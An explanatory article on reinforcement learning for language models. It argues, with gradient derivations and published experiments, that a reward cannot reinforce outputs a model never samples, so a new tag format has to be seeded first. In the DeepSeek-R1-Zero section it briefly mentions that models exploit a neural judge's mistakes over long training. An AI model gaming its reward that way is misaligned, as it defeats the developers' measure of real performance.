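# Why reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a language model already samples, and how to seed a new output format before adding rewards

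## How a reward changes a language model, and why an output that is never sampled gets no update

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its actions and making the high-scoring ones more likely. For a language model, an action is a piece of text. The model writes several answers to a question. A program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the high-scoring answers more probable. Since early 2025, many developers have used this method to build reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

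Many reasoning models mark off their steps with tags. Lambert's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models* gives the example of adding up the prime numbers below 20. A standard model lists the primes and gives 77, while a reasoning model works through the addition between opening and closing "think" tags and then gives 77. The tags let software separate the working from the answer. A model that hasn't been trained to use this layout will hardly ever produce it, so a developer who wants the layout has to introduce it.

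Adding a point to the score of every answer that contains the tags can fail to teach the model to use them, because the algorithm scores only what the model has written. If no answer contains the tags, no answer earns the point, and training has no tagged answer to strengthen. How much this matters depends on how rare the tags are and how many answers the developer can generate. The formula for the update gives the exact relationship.

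### Base models, samples and rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the network computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A base model is a language model that has only been trained to predict the next token of ordinary text. It continues whatever text it receives, so after a question it may write an answer, or more questions, as in an exam paper.

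In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible complete output y. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y. A sample, also called a rollout or trajectory, is one complete output that the policy generates during training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example answers that an engineer has written or collected, even if the model would never have produced them. Reinforcement learning instead uses texts sampled from the model and needs only a rule for scoring them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes two such rules. An accuracy reward gives points for a correct final answer, and a format reward gives points for placing the reasoning inside the designated tags. DeepSeek added the two with equal weight.

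A model's format rate is the share of its samples that have the required layout. Seeding is any step that raises this rate before the developer relies on a reward to strengthen the layout. The developer can wrap each question in a template, which is fixed text that tells or shows the model what to produce, or put a few worked examples in the prompt (a few-shot prompt). The developer can also write the opening tag and let the model continue from there (a prefill), or run a short stage of SFT first.

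That last option has a confusing name, because "cold start" can refer to either the presence or the absence of a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, "cold-start data" means the thousands of example answers used to fine-tune the base model before reinforcement learning. Raschka (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning LLMs*, applies "cold start" to the sister model DeepSeek-R1-Zero because it had no such stage. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026), which trains models to spot hateful memes, also defines its cold-start setting as reinforcement learning without a supervised warm-up. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) shows how both meanings could have arisen. It uses "Cold Start" as the heading for the fine-tuning stage, which is meant to mitigate an unstable "cold start phase"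 of reinforcement learning. The term "cold-start fine-tuning" is clearer because it can only mean the short supervised stage.

### The policy gradient

Take one prompt, and let R(y) be the reward for output y. The quantity that reinforcement learning tries to increase is the expected reward, which is the average reward over everything the model might write, each output counting in proportion to its probability:

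J = Σ π(y) R(y)

The sum runs over all possible outputs. Training changes the parameters of the network, and these enter the formula only through π. The gradient of J, which is the direction in parameter space that increases J fastest, is therefore

∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y)

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because the number of possible outputs is astronomically large. A step from elementary calculus gets round the problem. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), so ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇ log π(y). Substituting this gives

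∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y) = E[ R(y) ∇ log π(y) ]

where E stands for the average over outputs that the model itself generates. An average of that kind is easy to estimate: generate some samples, compute R(y) ∇ log π(y) for each, and take the mean. This is the policy gradient, and the algorithm that follows it in its plain form is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

The SFT update looks almost the same. It moves the parameters along ∇ log π of an example answer to raise that answer's log-probability. Davis and Recht (2025) say in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most reinforcement learning on language models looks like supervised learning, except that the model being trained generates the outputs. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) writes both methods as a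 single gradient formula that leaves open where the outputs come from and what weight each one gets.

For a rare output, the factor π(y) matters most. It lets us estimate a sum that is impossible to compute directly by averaging over samples, but it also weights each output by how often the model writes it. An output that is missing from a finite batch adds no term to the estimate, however large a reward it would have earned.

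Practical algorithms add one refinement. Probabilities always sum to one, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and it follows that E[∇ log π(y)] = 0. One can then subtract any fixed number b from the reward without changing the expected gradient:

∇J = E[ (R(y) − b) ∇ log π(y) ]

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this derivation token by token. Here b is the baseline, and R(y) − b is the sample's advantage. A good baseline is roughly the model's average reward for that prompt. Samples with rewards above the baseline then become more likely, those with rewards below it become less likely, and the gradient estimate becomes less noisy.

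### GRPO, and the group in which every sample scores the same

For years the standard algorithm for language models, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), obtained its baseline from a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. As *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* explains, DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops this critic to save computation. It generates a group of samples for each question and compares them with one another. With rewards r₁ to r_G for the G samples in a group, the advantage of sample i is

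Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose the only reward is one point for using the tags, and one sample in a group of 16 uses them. The mean reward is 1/16, or 0.0625. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) divides the summed squared deviations by the group size G, which gives a standard deviation of 0.242. The tagged sample gets an advantage of 0.9375 / 0.242 = 3.87, and each of the 15 others gets −0.0625 / 0.242 = −0.26. The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards the tagged sample and weakly away from each of the others.

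If no sample in a group has the tags, every reward is 0, so the mean, the numerators and the standard deviation are all 0. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing 0 by 0, so every advantage is exactly zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all 16 samples have the tags, but this is harmless because there is nothing left to learn.

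The full objective in *DeepSeek-R1* has two further parts, but neither helps when no sample in a group earns the reward. The first is the ratio between a sample's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that generated it, which the algorithm clips to keep each update small. This ratio multiplies the advantage, which is zero for every sample in such a group, so the product is also zero. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is an earlier copy of the same model. At the start of training, the reference model therefore produces the tags just as rarely.

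Engineers try to filter out such groups. In dynamic sampling, the trainer generates samples for an oversized set of prompts, often several times as large as the final batch, and discards every prompt whose samples all received the same reward. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this method and tries to reduce the computation it needs. Lambert lists the same filter among the common recipes for reasoning models, along with a cruder one that tests prompts in advance and keeps those on which the model succeeds about 20 to 80% of the time. These filters stop a run from using updates on groups with identical rewards, but they can't add a tagged sample to a group that has none.

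Adding an accuracy reward to the format reward can shrink the advantage of a tagged sample. Suppose that, of 16 samples, eight have the right answer and no tags, seven have a wrong answer and no tags, and one has a wrong answer inside perfect tags. Nine samples now score 1 and seven score 0. The tagged sample's advantage falls from 3.87 under the format reward alone to 0.88, the same as that of each untagged correct sample. If the tagged sample were instead one of the eight correct ones, it would score 2 and have an advantage of 2.36. Accuracy rewards can still produce updates when no sample has tags, but those updates concern the answers, and any effect on the tags is a by-product.

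### How often a rare format turns up

If each sample independently has probability p of carrying the tags, where p is the format rate, the chance that all K samples in a group lack them is (1 − p)^K. *MulFeRL* (2026) uses this expression to explain why hard prompts mostly produce groups without contrast. A group-based method therefore often has nothing to compare on the prompts where the model has the most to learn.

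DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 samples per step, 16 for each of 32 questions. If one output in ten thousand is tagged (p = 0.0001), a group of 16 contains a tagged sample with probability 0.0016, so only about one group in 625 carries any signal about the format. A whole batch of 512 contains a tagged sample with probability about 0.05, so about 19 steps in 20 have no tagged sample. At p = 0.05, a single group contains a tagged sample with probability 0.56, and a batch almost certainly contains several.

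The same arithmetic applies whether the rare output is a layout or a correct answer. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, reports that when the starting policy's probability of answering hard examples correctly is near zero, every sample in a group is wrong and the group yields no gradient. Its remedy begins by finding the questions on which all 16 attempts fail, which are those left unsolved at pass@16 (pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct). A supervised stage on worked solutions then comes before the rewards. Lambert mentions a similar threshold in the history of the field. Several sources suggest that reinforcement learning for reasoning became workable only with base models from about 2024 onwards, because models first needed a certain level of ability. This is a practitioner's summary and not a measurement, but it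 is what we would expect from the arithmetic.

### One logit: a reward compared with supervised fine-tuning

Learning depends on both how often a tagged sample appears and how much the model changes on average. To calculate the average change, we can reduce the model to a single logit z, so that the probability of using the tags is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p).

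If tagged outputs earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the expected reward is p, the probability of sampling a tagged output. The policy gradient with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), because each tagged sample pushes the logit up by 1 − p and a fraction p of samples are tagged on average. SFT on a tagged example maximises log p, whose derivative with respect to the logit is 1 − p. The factor p disappears because the engineer puts the example in the batch, so the model doesn't have to sample it.

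At p = 0.0001 the reward gives a gradient of 0.0001 and SFT gives 0.9999, a ratio of ten thousand. At p = 0.5 the ratio is only two. The gap is therefore large at the start of training and shrinks as the format becomes common.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation somewhat narrows the gap in update size between rare and common formats. Davis and Recht show that for rewards of 0 and 1, the expected GRPO update equals ∇p times a factor that depends on p and the group size. For a group of M samples, that factor approaches the square root of M − 1 as p goes to zero. With 16 samples, the limit is √15, or about 3.87, which is also the advantage of the only rewarded sample in a group. GRPO's expected update for a very rare format is thus nearly four times the plain one, but it is still proportional to p. Liu and colleagues object to the division because it gives extra weight to questions that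 are nearly always failed or nearly always solved, and their variant leaves it out. The extra weight helps a rare format, but a fourfold increase makes up little of a ten-thousandfold gap.

| Format rate p | Chance of a tagged sample in 16 | Chance in 512 | Gradient, plain reward | Gradient, GRPO with 16 samples | Gradient, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.9999 |
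| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.037 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.56 | nearly 1 | 0.0475 | 0.155 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.5 |

With 16 samples per question, GRPO's factor is at most 3.87. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Davis and Recht both derive that the factor becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)) for very large groups, which would be 100 at p = 0.0001. But this limit applies only when groups are large enough to contain successes regularly, which at this format rate requires well over ten thousand samples per question.

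The effect on training time is larger than the table may suggest, because slow progress at the start keeps the gradient small for longer. If the logit moves by exactly the expected gradient at every step, SFT takes about 10 steps to raise p from 0.0001 to 0.5, and the plain reward takes about 10,000. The reward needs only about 25 steps if p starts at 0.05, so nearly all of the 10,000 steps go into raising p from 0.0001 to 0.05, which SFT does in six or seven. These step counts don't carry over to real networks, which have millions or billions of parameters and other step sizes, but the proportions show why a short supervised stage can save more steps than it adds. A format that almost never appears is one case of a more general theorem, which is that the gradient of the expected reward is small whenever the reward varies little over the model's own samples.

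In the one-logit model, penalizing missing tags gives the same average update as rewarding their presence. A penalty of −1 for each untagged sample raises the logit by p, and untagged samples occur with frequency 1 − p, so the average is again p(1 − p). When p is small, the penalty gives frequent small updates, while the reward gives rare large ones. Under GRPO, even the small updates disappear when every sample in a group scores −1, because every advantage is then zero.

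*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* proposes a more promising approach, which is to change the weighting. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows ∇p, while maximum likelihood, the objective behind SFT, follows ∇p / p, which restores the missing factor of 1/p. The proposed method approximates this by summing the gradient over successful samples and dividing by the number of successes instead of the total number of samples. In one experiment, the researchers trained an image classifier from low initial success rates, with a reward of 1 for the right label. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress even with a very large number of samples per image, whereas supervised training improved steadily. The reweighted method learned from the same sparse successes available to REINFORCE and, with enough samples, came close to the supervised result.

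So part of the apparent limit of sampling comes from how the algorithm weights its successes, but reweighting can't remove the rest. If none of the N samples succeeds, the reweighted gradient is also zero, and reweighting can't amplify ∇p by more than a factor of N. For 16 samples and p = 0.0001, it multiplies the plain gradient by about 16, while maximum likelihood would multiply it by 10,000. *SERA* (2026) also notes that, with a fixed number of samples, the method's signal is weakest on the prompts where success is rarest, and it gives those prompts more samples. In the maze experiments with the reweighted method, the small model first went through a brief supervised phase to make sure its success rate was above zero.

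### What "never" means

Liu and colleagues write that if a base policy cannot sample a single trajectory with the correct final answer, reinforcement learning cannot improve it, because there is no reward signal. Davis and Recht say that no version of the policy gradient, however sophisticated, can help when neither the base model nor the engineer can generate correct answers. An engineer may not know how to solve a hard problem but can always write the two tags of a new format, so supervised training on that format is always possible.

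*The Invisible Leash* (2025) notes that a softmax over finite logits gives every token a positive probability, so a model can in principle sample any finite output that the generation rules allow. Many of these outputs are so unlikely that the paper calls them "effectively invisible under finite sampling". "Cannot sample" therefore has to mean "will not sample in as many attempts as the available compute allows".

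DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 samples, or about 5.3 million samples. If the format rate stayed at 0.0001 throughout, such a run would still produce about 530 tagged samples, and because each one raises the rate, later ones would come sooner. At a rate of one in a billion, the whole run would have about a 0.5% chance of producing even one. A student with a single graphics card might run only 100 steps of 64 samples, and at a rate of 0.0001 that run would more likely than not produce no tagged samples. Whether the same base model and reward teach the format can therefore depend on how many samples the run draws.

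The absolute version also overstates things in a second way. In the one-logit model, reward can raise the probability of the tags only when a sample contains them. In a real network, the same parameters produce every output, so an update from one text changes the probabilities of many others. A model rewarded for working step by step may become more likely to announce its working, and then to mark it off in some way, even if no sample contained the exact tags. The tags may also appear first on easy questions and then spread to hard ones. *The Invisible Leash* describes movement "from negligible toward observable probability", in which training can make an output likely enough to sample in practice, though its probability was above zero all along.

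Some of this spillover is systematic, but that part does little for rare outputs. When a sampled token gets a negative advantage, the softmax shifts the lost probability to the other tokens, and the push on each one's logit is proportional to the probability it already has. An opening tag with probability 0.0001 gets a ten-thousandth of the push, while most of it goes to the most likely of the other tokens. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) concludes that both positive and negative updates tend to concentrate probability on the top-ranked candidate. Any other effect that shared parameters have on an unsampled format depends on how the network happens to generalise, and the format reward does not steer it.

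A reward changes a model only through the samples the model produces, so an output too rare to appear among them gets no direct reinforcement. Under GRPO, when all the samples in a group get the same score, none of them is reinforced. Small indirect changes may nevertheless add up to new outputs over thousands of steps, and researchers still dispute whether models trained this way can produce outputs that their base models could not already sample.

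## Experiments in which reward alone barely moved the model

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved the general form of the one-logit result in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. They proved that if nearly all of a model's likely outputs for a prompt earn about the same reward, reinforcement learning on that prompt hardly changes the model, even when the reward is low. They then found many such prompts in standard datasets and measured how little reinforcement learning achieved on them. Later experiments on newer models show similar stalls, including one case in which the model never succeeded.

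### The reward has to vary

For a prompt x, let V(x) be the expected reward and STD(x) the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. The theorem is

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ(x) · STD(x)^(2/3)

The left side is the length of the gradient, which measures how strongly training on this prompt changes the model's parameters. L is the number of tokens in an output. γ(x) is the largest factor by which a small change in the parameters can change the logits, at any position in any output. If the rewards hardly vary, STD(x) is close to zero, so the gradient must be small too.

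The average reward doesn't appear on the right side. A model that earns the same reward for every answer it is likely to give, whether 0.1 or 0.6, gets almost no push towards an answer worth 1.

The proof splits outputs by whether their reward lies within a cut-off c of the average. Outputs within c contribute at most 2Lγc to the gradient, because under the softmax, raising one token's probability lowers the others', so the effects of nearly equal rewards nearly cancel out. The remaining outputs contribute at most 4Lγ times their total probability, which is at most STD²/c² by Chebyshev's inequality. Setting c = STD^(2/3) limits the two contributions to 2Lγ · STD^(2/3) and 4Lγ · STD^(2/3), which add up to the bound of 6Lγ · STD^(2/3).

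The one-logit model shows how loose the bound can be. With a format rate of 0.0001 and rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the reward is 0.01, and its 2/3 power is 0.046. L and γ are both 1, so the bound is 0.28, while the true gradient is 0.0001. The theorem therefore guarantees that the gradient vanishes as the standard deviation goes to zero, but it doesn't predict the gradient's size.

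The bound doesn't apply to SFT because the model doesn't have to sample the examples it trains on. An improbable answer gives a large loss, so the gradient generally stays large until the model has learned that answer.

Changing the optimiser doesn't solve the problem. Most developers use Adam, which rescales the gradient of a whole batch but leaves each prompt's share of it unchanged, so prompts with varied rewards still outweigh the rest. Razin and colleagues prove a matching bound for PPO. They did not study GRPO, but with rewards of 0 and 1 and groups of 16, GRPO multiplies the bound by at most 3.87, so the bound still goes to zero as the spread of rewards does.

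### Slow learning with perfect information

A run can stall because the model draws no good samples, or because the expected gradient is itself close to zero, in which case learning would be slow even with a perfect estimate of it. Drawing more samples would fix only the first problem.

To tell these apart, Razin and colleagues built tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the expected gradient exactly from the reward of every output. They used two sets of images (handwritten digits and small photographs) and a set of sentence pairs to be rated for similarity. They first trained the network on several labels per example, chosen partly at random, and it learned to spread its probability about evenly over them. In a second round of training, one label per example earned a reward of 1 and every other label earned −1. The network had already learned to give the rewarded label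 for 90% of the examples, but not for the other 10%, where almost every likely output therefore earned −1.

Reinforcement learning soon reached a high reward on 90% of the examples. It failed to do so in a reasonable time on the other 10%, even though it used the exact gradient and so had no sampling problem. SFT quickly reached the maximum reward on both groups. The researchers then raised the reward for wrong labels from −1 to 0.5, so that the difficult examples started with a fairly high average reward. Reinforcement learning still stalled on them, as the theorem predicts.

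They also worked out how long the delay lasts in a simplified setting, a linear classifier trained with a very small learning rate on orthogonal inputs, so that training on one input doesn't affect the rest. Reinforcement learning needs time of at least order 1/STD² to classify an example correctly, where STD is the standard deviation of the reward at the start. SFT needs at most order log(1/STD). If the initial standard deviation falls by a factor of ten, the lower bound for reinforcement learning grows about a hundredfold, while the upper bound for SFT grows by a constant amount.

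The one-logit model took about 10,000 steps with the reward and 10 with SFT. These counts fit this pattern, because at a standard deviation of 0.01, 1/STD² is 10,000 and log(1/STD) is 4.6.

### NarrativeQA: a model that continues the text instead of answering

Razin and colleagues ran their main experiments on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, two pretrained models that are small and old by current standards. Three of the datasets contained many prompts for which the reward had a low average and almost no spread. NarrativeQA was among the worst. Each of its prompts contains a question and a story passage, and the reward measures how much the output overlaps with a reference answer.

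The pretrained T5 model often continued the passage instead of answering the question. Such continuations all have about the same small overlap with the answer, so they earn roughly the same low reward. A developer who wants a base model to write tags faces much the same problem, because the texts the model usually produces all lack them.

The average reward on the training prompts was 0.110 before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning alone lowered it slightly, to 0.101. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone reached 0.493, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning reached 0.537. The test prompts showed a similar gap, 0.116 against 0.544.

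The researchers tried the usual remedies for a run that isn't learning, with three settings of each:

| Training on NarrativeQA | Average training reward |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.101 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.012 to 0.053 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 0.044 to 0.077 |
| Bonus for entropy | 0.011 to 0.080 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 0.537 |

All nine runs ended below the default. A higher learning rate enlarges every update, including those from prompts that already dominated the batch. A higher temperature flattens the model's probabilities, and an entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping them flat. Both make the outputs more varied, but random variety seldom leads towards a good answer because there are so many possible texts.

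Reinforcement learning did much better where the rewards varied or already started high. On IMDB, where the task is to continue film reviews in a positive tone, it raised the average reward from 0.831 to 0.890, slightly above SFT's 0.880. It also achieved higher training rewards than SFT on translation and dialogue. Across datasets, its disadvantage against SFT grew with the share of prompts whose rewards varied little. The tests with exact gradients matter because this is a correlation and the datasets differ in other ways.

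If SFT is needed only to create some spread in the rewards, a small amount should be enough. Razin and colleagues reduced the supervised stage on NarrativeQA to 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the optimisation steps. Reinforcement learning then reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. The shortened stage alone left the model noticeably worse than full SFT, but it greatly reduced the number of prompts with almost no spread in reward, and reinforcement learning closed most of the gap.

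This is the study's best evidence for seeding a format with a small number of examples. However, the researchers used small models and a reward for overlap with reference answers, and they did not test a tag format. The 1% is also a share of a large dataset, so it doesn't translate directly into a number of examples for another task.

### A newer model with partial credit

A small experiment in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) produced a similar contrast on a more recent model. Sagtani and Garg trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, to diagnose faults in the training of other models. Each task gives the model a broken configuration and log excerpts. The model has to return the fault code, some computed quantities and the corrected settings in a fixed structure, and a program awards partial credit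 for each item.

In the pilot, the untrained model scored 0.311 on the hard tasks. It scored 0.314 after 15 steps of GRPO and 0.785 after one pass of SFT over 1,200 correct answers. Fifteen steps is a very short run, so the researchers later ran GRPO for 60 steps. The score rose from 0.309 to 0.325 on the hard tasks and from 0.340 to 0.370 on tasks with unfamiliar wording and parameters. Two passes of SFT instead raised these scores to 0.828 and 0.855.

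The reward was well above zero from the start, so GRPO had something to reinforce. But even with partial credit, the model can have little to learn from if every sample gets the same items right. The results for individual fault types suggest this may have happened. On the two types where the untrained model scored lowest, 0.111 and 0.116, 60 steps of GRPO added only 0.002 each. The largest gains on the hard tasks, just under 0.07, came on types where it had scored 0.41 and 0.55. These are averages over 5 to 15 tasks per type, and Sagtani and Garg did not report how much the rewards varied within each group at the start.

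The small size of the run may also explain the result. It used 7,680 samples (60 steps of 16 prompts, with 8 samples per prompt), against about 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The learning rate was low, and there was only one training seed. The supervised answers also came from the program that generated the tasks, so they were as good as such examples can be. The experiment shows that the model learned very little from reward in a run of this size, but not what it would have learned in a longer one.

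A second result fits the theorem more closely. Training the SFT model for another 60 steps with GRPO raised the hard score only from 0.828 to 0.830. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that SFT had left imperfect, all three evaluation samples received the same score. Sagtani and Garg hypothesize that the model was making the same mistake every time, so a group would often have had no differences in reward to learn from, even though the average reward was high. Three samples per task are too few to measure the spread well.

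### A search task with no successes

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find paths in a star-shaped graph, where several branches lead out from one central node. The model receives a list of the connections, the central node and the node at the end of one branch, and has to write out the path between those two nodes. On the hard version, which has ten branches and ten nodes on each path, the model produced no correct path during training, so it never earned the reward.

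Plain reinforcement learning had no effect because every reward was zero. The algorithm was a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The researchers then tried three methods meant to extract more information from rare rewards, but all three failed on the hard graphs, for different reasons.

VinePPO gives credit to individual steps of an answer. It has the model finish the answer several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, then compares the average rewards. If all of these continuations fail, both averages are zero and the step gets no credit, so rewarding intermediate steps still depends on the model sometimes reaching a successful final answer.

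Progress rewards make the same comparison but have a different model, called the prover, finish the answers. With a prover as weak as the model in training, every step again got zero credit. The researchers then used two stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These gave non-zero credit about 50% and 60% of the time, yet the trained model still solved nothing and often fell into repeating characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too unlike the model. A step that helps a stronger model may be useless to one that can't continue from it, so rewarding that step may not make a full success more likely.

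The third method, best-of-N fine-tuning, encourages varied answers by optimising the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds. It weights samples by how often the model fails, and because the model almost always failed, the weights became very large. The researchers say the resulting updates against failed answers drove the model into repetitive text. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model stopped the repetition, but the success rate stayed at zero.

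All the methods solved a small version with three branches and three nodes per path, where the untrained model already succeeded about 20% of the time. A basic programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the failures.

### Why easier graphs produced a first reward

The researchers then left the algorithm unchanged and mixed the hard graphs with an equal number of graphs that had five branches and five nodes per path. The model learned to solve both kinds with plain reinforcement learning.

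A shorter task gives the model fewer chances to go wrong. Suppose a model picks a branch at random and then follows each connection correctly half of the time. The easier graph has five branches and a path of five nodes, which means four connections, so the model succeeds with probability 1/5 × (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 80. The hard graph has ten branches and nine connections, so the probability is 1/10 × (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 5,120. The model would start to receive rewards on the easier graphs long before it did on the hard ones.

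Those rewards help with the hard graphs because the model uses the same parameters for both. The theorem from Razin and colleagues limits the gradient from a prompt's own rewards, but not how far training on other prompts can change the model's answer to that prompt. In the graph task, a model trained only on the five-branch graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the model had learned reusable skills, such as following a branch to its end, going back and trying the next one. Once it combines such skills, a correct path becomes likely enough to sample, and the reward can strengthen it directly.

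Some of the easier graphs taught habits that didn't carry over:

| Training graphs, in equal shares | What happened in training | Result on the hard graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard graphs only | Reward stayed at zero | None solved |
| Hard, plus 5 branches with 5 nodes | Model learned both | About 85% solved |
| Hard, plus 2 branches with 5 nodes | Reward levelled off near 0.5 | No help |
| Hard, plus 5 branches with 2 nodes | Reward levelled off near 0.5 | No help |
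| All four kinds | Reward reached 1.0 | Solved |

With two branches, the model often explored only two before answering, which is usually too few when there are ten. With two nodes per path, it could look up the answer directly in the list of connections without learning to backtrack. In both cases it mastered the easy half of the data and failed the other half, which explains the reward of about 0.5.

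It can be hard to guess which easier tasks will transfer. The mixture of all four kinds worked without such a guess, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including every easier version available. They tested this on one task and one small model, and the method needs at least one version that the model already solves occasionally. In an earlier blog post, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) say that SFT on correct solutions from a stronger model also helped on the graph task. They left it out of the main comparison to study what can be done without such solutions.

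### Worked solutions only where the model fails

A developer who has worked solutions can reserve them for the questions the model keeps getting wrong. In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) first compared SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics questions of different difficulty. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each of 1,000 questions eight times, then trained one copy of the model with each method for 120 steps. Reinforcement learning did better on questions that the original model had answered correctly at least three times out of eight. SFT did better on questions that the original model had always missed, but it also made the model fail some questions it had previously solved.

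Eight failures don't prove that a model can't solve a question. A model that solves a question 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row with probability 0.66. The hardest category therefore mixes questions the model can't solve with questions it would solve given more attempts, which may be why reinforcement learning made some progress there too.

The ReLIFT method runs ordinary GRPO and identifies questions on which every sample is wrong. For each one, it adds a worked solution to a store after checking that the final answer is right. In the experiments, DeepSeek-R1 wrote these solutions. Whenever the store holds enough solutions for a batch, the trainer takes one SFT step on them and returns to GRPO. The SFT steps are frequent early in training and become rarer as the model improves.

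ReLIFT averaged 52.6% over six benchmarks, against 46.9% for reinforcement learning alone and 49.0% for SFT alone. It used about 8,000 worked solutions, while SFT alone used 46,000. A short SFT stage with the same number of solutions as ReLIFT, followed by reinforcement learning, reached 50.8%. This simpler order therefore gave most of the gain over reinforcement learning alone, and choosing the questions during training added 1.8 points.

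The choice of questions mattered within ReLIFT. When Ma and colleagues filled the store with questions the model could sometimes solve, the score fell to 45.5%, below reinforcement learning alone. Adding an SFT step on the same batch after every GRPO step lowered it to 23.8%. ReLIFT's advantage was also smaller on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, where it scored 45.0%, compared with 44.0% for SFT and 43.1% for reinforcement learning.

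A trainer can also show the model the beginning of a worked solution as a hint and let it finish. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one such method. In the first pass through the data, the model answers every question unaided. If all of its samples for a question fail, the trainer reveals the first part of the reference solution in the next pass. The model then answers both with and without the hint, and the method keeps a hinted answer only if it scores higher than every unaided one. This check is necessary because part of someone else's solution can also confuse the model.

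Hints, like easier graphs, make success more likely because they leave fewer steps to get right. But the model eventually has to succeed without them. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes using hints at large scale. The trainer inserts partial reasoning into difficult questions and reveals less of it as the model improves. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write the hints and scores each hint partly on how well its benefit transfers.

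Easier questions are a less promising way to get the first rewards for a tag format, because a model that hasn't learned the tags is unlikely to write them even when the question is easy. A prefill or template is the closest equivalent of a partial solution, but the model may still depend on it after training.

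## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a tag format obtained with a prompt and a reward

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, released in January 2025 alongside DeepSeek-R1, is the best-known model to have learned a tag format without supervised examples. DeepSeek described the tags in the prompt, then rewarded the model for using them and for answering correctly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) takes the run as showing that multi-step reasoning and self-checking can come purely from reinforcement learning. The prompt and the base model both contributed more than that description implies.

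### The base model and the template

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of them active for each token. It skipped SFT, the usual next step, because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

DeepSeek placed every training question inside a template. The template first describes a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant thinks through the problem before answering. It then shows a pair of "think" tags for the reasoning, followed by a pair of "answer" tags for the answer, with placeholder words inside each pair. The question comes next, and the prompt ends with "Assistant:", where the model takes over. The template contains no worked example. It also gives no advice on how to reason, because DeepSeek wanted to observe how the reasoning developed by itself.

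A base model continues whatever text it receives, so a passage that names the tags and shows their order makes a tagged reply much more likely. The template changes the prompt x, and therefore π(y|x), without changing the model's parameters.

### The rewards and the training run

For a maths question, the accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise. The model had to put its answer in a specified place, such as a box, so that a program could find it. For a programming question, the model's code was run against a set of tests. The introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* says the reward depended solely on correct answers, but the methods section also includes the equally weighted format reward. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because models tend to find and exploit such a judge's mistakes over a long training run.

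DeepSeek generated 8,192 samples at a time, split them at random into 16 batches of 512, and trained on each batch once. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through the questions. It used 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours, which DeepSeek says cost $202,000, not counting the base model.

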